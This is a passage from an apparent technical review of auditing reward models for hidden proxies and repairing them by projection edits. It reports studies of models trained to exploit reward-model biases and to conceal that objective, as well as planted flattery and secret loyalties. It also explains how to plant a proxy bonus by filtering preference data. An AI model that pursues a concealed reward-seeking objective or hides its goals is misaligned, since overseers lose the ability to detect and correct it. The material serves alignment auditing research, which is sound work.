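Their alternative, the Explainer Divergence Score, is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell from an explanation whether a network is spurious or clean. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean networks from different random starting points. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 60 networks. They tested integrated gradients, a training-example method and a concept-extraction method other than TCAV on two sets of simple computer-drawn shapes.

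| Explanation | Score on dSprites | Score on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98 percent accurate even on heatmaps of images that had no artefact and belonged to unaffected classes, where people see no obvious sign of a problem.

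The two studies are compatible because Cardozo and colleagues show that the explanations contain information about the artefact, while Adebayo and colleagues show that people do not extract it. The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, some with the artefact it was later tested on and some without. The experiments leave open whether a classifier trained on networks that use a stripe would recognise one that uses noise, which is closer to the task of detecting an unknown proxy. An auditor with one suspect reward model has no labelled networks, so the results of Adebayo and colleagues are the better guide to what a person can do with a map. A developer who can train dozens of small reward models could try the classifier approach.

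### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reported a blind trial in which four teams of human auditors investigated a language model with a hidden fault. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that described these errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

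The resulting model also exploited the other five errors, although no training example had rewarded this. It also exploited new errors described in its prompt. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly. They then trained it to hide this objective.

The auditors had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list related behaviours. A report counted as correct if it traced the habit to the supposed errors of reward models and listed more than 90 percent of those errors. The researchers confirmed beforehand that the model could list all 52 errors when asked directly about the fictional study that catalogued them.

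| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

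Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Team 3 prefilled an opening in which the model seemed to be making private notes about what not to mention, and some continuations referred to reward models.

All three successful teams solved the task by finding the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01 percent of a collection of 4.5 million texts. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked at which autoencoder features were active. This is weaker evidence for interpretability tools than it appears, because the researchers later found that a simple semantic search, which needs no access to the model, also worked. With the same sentence as the query, it ranked one of the synthetic documents 20th. The autoencoder still did better in some cases, such as when the search started from a conversation in which the model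 put chocolate in a recipe.

The game did not measure a false-alarm rate, because every team examined the same faulty model. The teams also knew they were looking for concerning behaviour. Some spent time investigating harmless oddities, for example by searching for coded messages in the facts the model added in brackets.

The audited model was a policy, and the errors it exploited were fictional, so the game does not show how well anyone can audit a reward model. Interrogation and prefilling don't carry over, since a reward model with a scalar head only returns a number. The successful teams also relied on documents that described the errors explicitly, whereas a reward model learns a proxy from thousands of comparisons that never mention it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some of their techniques may work less well when a behaviour comes from such diffuse influences.

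The design of the auditing game carries over to reward models. One group plants the fault and keeps it secret, the grading rule is fixed in advance, and comparison with a team that has less access shows how much the extra access helps. Training data is probably useful here too, so auditors should ask for a reward model's preference pairs as well as its weights.

### Larger trials on language models

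Anthropic later released an open version of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Simple questioning did not uncover its objective, but one autoencoder feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the supposed errors. Nobody ran an auditing game on this version. *Diff Mining* (2026) shows that a reference model can help uncover the fictional biases. Comparing its next-word predictions with those of a model trained on the biases brought up words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", each linked to one bias, and "AI", their common theme.

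*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of test on 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalties. The auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0 percent. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and pushing the model's activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone, but the auditor did not use it or could not separate it from noise.

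The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so these detection rates reflect a generous scoring rule. The rates also depended on how the model learned the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but the tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations. Preference pairs are more like example conversations than documents, so the lower rates are the better guide for a reward model.

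### Running the trial on a reward model

No published trial appears to have planted a proxy in a reward model's training pairs, hidden it from auditors, and counted both detections and false alarms. These parts exist separately, and a developer could combine them.

The cleanest way to plant a proxy is to drop pairs from the training data. Suppose the proxy is a keyword, such as the "AI" that *Alignment Tampering* tested for. The developer takes the pairs in which only one response contains the keyword. They keep every pair in which that response won, and a random fraction *k* of those in which it lost. If the response with the keyword leads by a true score gap of *q*, people choose it with odds of $e^q$. Dropping the losses multiplies these odds by 1/*k*, so the gap that best fits the remaining data is

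$$q + \ln(1/k)$$

The ideal reward model for this data therefore adds a bonus of ln(1/*k*) to every response that contains the keyword. Keeping a third of the losses plants a bonus of 1.1 points, and keeping a ninth plants 2.2 points, so a trial can include weak and strong proxies. Every remaining label is a human choice, and no responses are rewritten in a style that could reveal the planted proxy.

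*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies an extreme version of this filter to restaurant reviews instead of preference pairs. Its training set contains only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that don't, and its test set contains 4,279 reviews that break this pattern. Because the training set has no exceptions, *k* is 0 and the planted bonus has no upper limit, which makes the proxy unrealistically easy to find.

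A proxy can also depend on the prompt. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in medical language models, such as recommending a lower dose for Asian patients. They used 1,500 examples in which the patient had the relevant feature and 500 similar ones without it. In those 500, they reversed the preferred answer so that the model would learn to show the bias only when the feature was present.

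The trial also needs clean reward models. Dropping the same number of pairs at random makes their training sets as large as those of the models with the planted proxy. Each version needs several random seeds, because the same training procedure can produce different rewards.

The developer has to confirm that the proxy is present before the audit starts. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two requirements in advance for 13 AuditBench models. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and the lower end of the 95 percent interval for its lead over the unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Only 7 passed, and it would have been unfair to count an auditor's failure to find anything in the other six as a miss. For a reward model with a planted keyword bonus, the developer can measure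 the bonus directly by scoring matched pairs with and without the keyword.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) checks for a proxy triggered by the prompt by inserting the trigger just before the response begins and testing whether the reward model reverses its ranking of two responses. A developer should repeat the test with ordinary words in place of the trigger, because some rankings are so close that any change to the prompt could reverse them.

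Models with a planted proxy should otherwise resemble normal ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace found that training a bias into a model often damaged its general abilities, and that this damage was linked to how easily an auditor could find the bias. Their automated auditor, run on 163 models with biases about race, gender or age, found the race bias most often and the age bias least often. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more about the bias in their internal activations (a rank correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender bias, those with better conversational ability revealed less (−0.40). One planted proxy and one training method are therefore not enough to estimate a detection rate.

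The auditors then receive the planted and clean models in random order, with the access and time they would have in a real audit. They should not know how many models have a planted proxy. For each model, they submit a list of suspected proxies, limited in length so that they can't succeed by listing everything.

A clean reward model may still have natural proxies, so an auditor who reports that it favours long answers may be right. The developer should therefore test every reported proxy with matched pairs on new prompts, and count it as a false alarm only if the effect is absent or negligible.

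### The closest trials so far

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy came closest to this test when they added artificial bonuses to a reward model's scores to check their automatic search. Their trusted judge was the same reward model with the bonus subtracted. They tested only the step that proposes candidate features, with 10 attempts per setting. Five successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 24 to 76 percent.

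The bonus was also added after the network had produced its score, so it did not affect the activations. This is an easy way to test methods that need only scores, but attribution, TCAV and sparse autoencoders cannot find such a proxy. Testing those methods requires a reward model that has learned the proxy in training.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows that a reward model will learn a planted rule. The model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. In the training data, four of the foods always came from the same category, such as fruit, so "choose whatever is not a fruit" always worked. On sets built around other categories, the reward model often scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the planted rule, but they did not ask auditors to find it.

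In the auditing game, a simple search matched the autoencoder's discovery, so a trial on reward models should also search the preference pairs as a baseline. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for features that predict which response won. On the public benchmark RewardBench 2, it found length, formatting and refusal wording without being told to look for them. In the safety portion, an apologetic refusal multiplied a response's odds of being preferred by as much as 161. In the maths portion, a teacherly opening predicted the winner. The search did not examine any reward model, so it shows which proxies a model could learn from the data, and matched pairs are needed to test which of them a particular model learned.

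## Removing a proxy from the reward head and checking the repair

An auditor who has found a direction for a proxy in the hidden state can test whether it causes the bias by removing it from the reward head. If it does, matched pairs that differ only in the proxy should then get almost equal scores, and pairs that differ in other ways should keep their score gaps. The same edit can serve as the repair, since it needs no training and changes only the reward head.

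### The projection edit

Let *v* be the proxy direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* the vector that enters the head. The part of *h* along *v* is $(v\cdot h)\,v$. Subtracting a multiple *a* of it from every hidden state gives the score

$$w_r\cdot\big[h - a\,(v\cdot h)\,v\big] + b = \big[w_r - a\,(w_r\cdot v)\,v\big]\cdot h + b$$

Editing every hidden state therefore gives exactly the same scores as editing the head once. For several directions, let the columns of *U* be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span them, and let $P = UU^\top$. The edit is then

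$$w_{\mathrm{new}} = w_r - a\,P\,w_r$$

and for every direction *v* in the span,

$$w_{\mathrm{new}}\cdot v = (1-a)\,(w_r\cdot v)$$

With *a* = 1 the head's weight on the proxy direction is zero, and with *a* above 1 that weight changes sign. Suppose $w_r = (3,4)$, where the first entry of the hidden state stands for accuracy and the second for confident wording. The proxy direction is (0,1), so $P\,w_r = (0,4)$.

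| *a* | New head | Points per unit of accuracy | Points per unit of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 1.25 | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 |

With *a* = 1.25, the model penalises confident wording.

A direction estimated from data rarely isolates the proxy this well. Suppose confident rewrites also tend to be slightly more accurate, so that they move the hidden state by (1,2) on average. If the auditor scales this vector to length 1 and removes it with *a* = 1, the new head is (0.8, −0.4). The average rewrite now gains no reward, as intended, but a unit of accuracy adds only 0.8 points instead of 3.

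The average rewrite gains no reward after the edit simply because of how *v* was built. If *v* is the average difference between the two versions of a set of pairs, removing it with *a* = 1 always sets the average effect on those pairs to zero, whatever *v* represents. Checking whether the edit removed the proxy therefore requires pairs that were not used to build *v*.

### HARVE and RewardHackBench

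In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) applied the edit to eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They first built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each contain a good answer and a "hacked" one with a hidden fault. For the 784 pairs about law, policy or compliance, two lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to add one fault while keeping its length and structure. For example, the hacked answer to a tenant with unreliable heating cites a court case that does not exist. Other faults include leaving out part of a legal test and deleting words such as "likely" from claims that need them. The remaining 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of off-topic answers and polished answers with errors.

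The models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of the test pairs, but some did far worse than chance on particular faults. GRM-Llama-3.2 chose the good answer only 21 percent of the time when the hacked version lacked the caveats.

The repair has four steps:

1. Find the three or four legal categories on which the model does worst, using about 20 training pairs per category.
2. Keep the "fooled" pairs, in which the model scores the hacked answer higher.
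3. In each category, average the hidden state of the hacked answer minus that of the good answer over the fooled pairs, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Remove the span of these directions from the head, with a strength *a* chosen separately for each model.

The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer, in percent, before and after the edit. The last column gives the largest drop, in percentage points, in any of the broad categories or domains tested.

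| Reward model | *a* | Targeted categories | RM-Bench (Hard) | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2 → 85.5 | 56.9 → 62.0 | Code, 7.0 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9 → 78.9 | 59.6 → 59.5 | Safe requests it should answer, 5.5 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 46.5 → 82.9 | 53.0 → 56.6 | Maths, 7.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 1.25 | 75.1 → 92.4 | 69.4 → 70.9 | Code, 1.3 |
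| RM-Mistral 7B | 2.50 | 67.9 → 90.3 | 44.4 → 65.1 | None |
| FsfairX 8B | 1.75 | 57.5 → 87.0 | 50.5 → 54.4 | Fake authority, 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B | 1.10 | 65.9 → 84.4 | 54.7 → 61.2 | Polished answers with errors, 4.7 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1.60 | 73.2 → 88.4 | 62.7 → 63.8 | Polished answers with errors, 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues report average gains of 21.1 points on the targeted categories and 2.4 points on RM-Bench. Averaging their results for the eight models gives higher gains of 24.0 and 5.3 points, although the RM-Bench gain falls to 3.1 without RM-Mistral. They also write that accuracy on the other RewardHackBench categories rose for all eight models, but it fell for three, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. InternLM2 1.8B lost accuracy in four of the five RM-Bench domains, including 4.4 points on chat.

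Every chosen strength is above 1, so every edit reversed the sign of the component it targeted. With *a* = 1.10, the head penalises each hacking direction a tenth as strongly as it used to reward it. With *a* = 2.50, the penalty is 1.5 times the old reward. People want invented court cases to be penalised, but the hacking directions overlapped with a direction that separates long, elaborate good answers from short ones (an average cosine of 0.40), so a reversed edit may also penalise elaboration.

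An edit can also remove much of the head. For InternLM2 1.8B, the direction for reasoning that favours the user's side had a cosine of 0.68 with $w_r$, so that direction alone accounts for 46 percent of the head's squared length. This may be why the model lost accuracy in so many domains.

One argument for the method, based on cosine similarity, is weaker than it appears. Selecting fooled pairs raised the average cosine between the hacking directions and $w_r$ from −0.05 to 0.24, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that these pairs isolate what the model rewards. But the model scores the hacked answer higher in every fooled pair, so the average difference must have a positive component along $w_r$. Some directions also came from only three fooled pairs.

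The researchers also argue that hacking arises from directions that interact. Removing only the part of each direction that matches the elaboration direction changed accuracy on the targeted categories by −0.8 points, removing only the rest changed it by +5.3, and removing whole directions changed it by +16.7. With a linear head, however, the effects of the two partial edits on the average score gap add up exactly to the effect of the whole edit at the same strength. Accuracy can still rise by more than the sum of the partial changes, because a ranking changes only when its score gap crosses zero.

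### Easy pairs and hard pairs

*RM-Bench* (2024) uses three versions of each response: a concise one, a longer one, and a longer one with Markdown formatting. It compares every version of the better response with every version of the worse one. Hard accuracy covers the comparisons in which the worse response has the more elaborate style, Easy accuracy those in which the better response does, and Normal accuracy those in which the styles match. As *Patterning in Practice* points out, a model that relies on length or formatting does well on Easy and poorly on Hard. A model that penalizes them does the opposite, so a gain on Hard can come from a new bias against length and formatting.

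One method tested in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts that estimate. On FsfairX, it raised Hard accuracy from 49.8 to 80.1 percent but lowered Easy accuracy from 88.4 to 59.6 percent. The overall average stayed at 71.3 percent.

The HARVE experiments used only the Hard pairs, so the gains could come partly from a new dislike of elaborate answers. Scoring the same eight edited models on Easy pairs would show whether they do. The researchers also considered RM-Bench results when they chose *a*, so RM-Bench is not an independent test of the edit.

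### Five biases in five reward models

Fein and colleagues used the same edit, mostly with *a* = 1. They call it null-space projection because it removes the chosen directions from the hidden state. They tested three Skywork-V2 models, one model from AllenAI, and an older model built on DeBERTa.

For length, they used their maths test, which compares short and long correct solutions with an incorrect one. A language model wrote the long solutions by expanding the short ones to two or three times their length. The length direction is the average hidden state of the long correct solutions minus that of the short ones. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

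| Reward model | Short correct, before → after | Long correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The edit narrowed the gap between the columns both for DeBERTa, which rewarded length, and for the four models that penalised it, because the formula removes the component along *v* whatever its sign. DeBERTa's 83.7 percent came entirely from length, and without it the model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

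To test for bias against uncertainty, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer was the hedged one, and the edit removed nearly all of this penalty. But the edit also weakened a preference the team wanted to keep. On maths questions that Skywork-Llama could answer, the model had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one, and after the edit it did so only 59.9 percent of the time.

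A related test appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers and checked whether the level the model preferred matched its ability to pick the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, the rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 with *a* = 1, then fell to 0.01 with *a* = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama, it started at 0.35, stayed there with *a* = 0.5 and fell to 0.13 with *a* = 1. Skywork-Llama's confidence direction evidently contained useful information as well as bias, so removing it completely did harm. These results give reason to distrust strengths above 1 without a check of what else the direction contains.

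For position bias, the team moved the correct option through positions A to D of multiple-choice questions and removed one direction per position. On maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. Skywork-Qwen 0.6B improved only from 17.2 to 16.0, and Skywork-Llama did not improve.

The length direction also worked on text unlike the maths problems. On RewardBench 2, removing it cut the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length from 0.611 to 0.067. For AllenAI-Llama, the correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441. This rise is consistent with a correct repair, which should raise the model's scores for long responses because it penalised padding in the controlled test. The positive correlation before the edit may only reflect that longer responses in RewardBench 2 are often better.

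### Why some newer models penalise length

Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers. They did not test this by retraining a model without the curation, but the training loss offers a possible mechanism.

Suppose long answers contain useful detail worth 1 point on average, so people choose them 73 percent of the time. A developer drops comparisons until long and short answers win equally often. The reward model that best fits the remaining data has to give both the same average score. If it still gives 1 point for the detail, it must take 1 point away for length. A padded answer, such as one of the long maths solutions, has the length without the detail, so it loses a point.

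Research that Lamparth and colleagues cite found a similar tradeoff. Balancing response lengths in the data, or giving length its own output, weakened the link between score and length but lowered overall accuracy. Failures more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

### Agreement and writing style

Flattery was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a user's guess ("I think the answer is ...") to questions that the reward models answered correctly without it. The models preferred agreeing with a wrong guess in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The researchers then removed a direction that separates agreement from disagreement. On varied reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen 8B's agreement with wrong guesses fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent. But its agreement with helpful guesses, meaning correct ones on questions it would have got wrong by itself, also fell, from 57.0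 to 16.8 percent. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama got worse in both respects. Its agreement with wrong guesses rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, and its agreement with helpful ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

A good reward model would reward agreement only when the user is right. Removing an agreement direction from a linear head can't achieve this, because it lowers the score for agreement by about the same amount whether the user is right or wrong. A second edit might work if another direction separated harmful agreement from useful agreement. Linear classifiers trained to find one had AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing.

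The fifth bias is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured the probability of each of 4,800 responses under one language model relative to a panel of nine others, and correlated this relative probability with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

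Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position low-complexity biases because removing a few directions largely corrects them. They call flattery and model style high-complexity biases. To support this division, they trained a linear classifier to detect each bias, removed the classifier's direction and trained another. The AUROC fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77 for length, and from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style. One direction therefore seems to hold most of what a linear classifier can detect about style, which fits poorly with the claim that style is too complex for a linear edit. The evidence that flattery is too complex is much stronger, because the edit failed to correct it.

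### Accuracy and the size of the score gaps

The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The largest losses were 2.2 points for DeBERTa, which started at only 26.4 percent, and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama. Fein and colleagues tested whether the loss was smaller than 5 points, and it was. However, 5 points is about the difference between first and fifth place on the leaderboard, so a model could pass the test with a loss that matters to most users.

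Accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. The combined length, position and uncertainty edits shrank one Skywork model's average gap between preferred and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.0, although no Skywork model lost more than 1.7 points of accuracy. Shrinking every gap to a quarter affects a policy in the same way as making the penalty strength β four times larger, so the policy would change much less during training. A developer who trained one policy on each version of the reward model might then credit the repair with an improvement that came from weaker optimisation.

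The edit also worked in best-of-64 selection. Among responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04. This within-prompt correlation is the relevant one because best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt. The length correction that hurt FsfairX on Easy pairs did worse on this measure (0.12), even though it nearly eliminated the correlation pooled across all prompts. On maths problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, but almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

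### Editing, fine-tuning or leaving the model alone

A follow-up to HARVE with the same first author compares these options directly. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, prepared an edit for each of seven attributes, such as length, hedging and emoji use, and let the method choose which to apply to a new dataset. It chooses without seeing which responses people preferred. They compared it with two kinds of fine-tuning on five reward models. One added artificial comparisons made from existing preference data (RRM), and the other added responses rewritten to change one attribute. The average accuracies were:

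| | RM-Bench (Hard) | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning, RRM | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten responses | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| One edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| Up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

Editing did best on average, though fine-tuning with RRM beat it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. The benchmarks also favour edits that penalise style. In every Arena-StyleConflict comparison, people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. The method picks the edit strength that changes scores the most, and the only safeguard was that accuracy on ordinary preference data could fall by at most 2 points.

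Which direction the team removed mattered more than whether they made one edit or several. Removing the direction that a sparse autoencoder's decoder assigns to an attribute raised accuracy by only about half a point on each benchmark. Removing the direction in which hidden states vary together with the attribute gave the gains in the table. An autoencoder feature with a convincing name may therefore be a poor guide to what to remove. The better-performing direction also includes whatever tends to accompany the attribute, which can include quality.

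In HARVE, editing beat fine-tuning by about 17 points on the targeted categories, but the fine-tuned models were trained on only 628 or 942 pairs, with their heads frozen. A fair comparison needs more data and a control trained only on ordinary pairs, as in the RewardExplainer repair. Fine-tuning can change how the layers below the head combine features, so it is the more promising option for flattery. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that a penalty during training made a reward model less susceptible to flattering wrong answers.

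Shinoda and colleagues changed the network below the head without training it. They found neurons whose activations rose or fell with five surface features, such as length and bold text, and fixed those activations at their median values. On RM-Bench, Easy accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points for the two models they edited. Hard accuracy rose by 1.9 points for one and fell by 0.8 for the other, so the method did little harm but also brought little improvement.

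Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small language models using the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral as the reward. Qwen3-4B's average answer grew from 274 to 331 words with the original, but only to 285 with the edited version. An LLM judge rated the quality of its answers at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited version. For Llama-3.2-3B, the quality ratings were nearly identical (4.02 and 4.01), but the edited version led to shorter and less flattering answers. RM-Mistral gained the most from editing on two of the three benchmarks, so these results probably overstate how well the method works.

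Leaving the model unchanged is still reasonable when the proxy's measured effect is small compared with the usual gap between good and bad responses, or when a repair loses as much on Easy pairs as it gains on Hard ones.

### Checks after an edit

1. Measure the proxy's effect on matched pairs from prompts that played no part in building the direction or choosing *a*. An effect clearly below zero means that the edit went too far.
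2. Repeat the edit with random directions. In a hidden state with 4,096 entries, four random directions contain about 0.1 percent of the head's squared length, so removing them should change almost nothing. If the bias shrinks anyway, something is wrong with the test.
3. Score pairs in which the proxy accompanies the better response as well as pairs in which it accompanies the worse one, and report the two results separately.
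4. Compare accuracy in each domain, using the same test pairs before and after. If the edit reverses 10 percent of the rankings in 1,000 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the change in accuracy is about 2 points either way, so a smaller test cannot rule out a loss of 2 points.
5. Test the other candidate proxies again, because a policy that can no longer exploit one bias may turn to another, as Lamparth and colleagues warn.
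6. Compare the average score gaps before and after, and adjust β before training a policy on the edited model.
7. Look at the comparisons whose ranking changed. Fein and colleagues found 257 such pairs on RewardBench 2 after the uncertainty edit and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, so the edit had moved the rankings in the intended direction on text unlike the examples that defined it.
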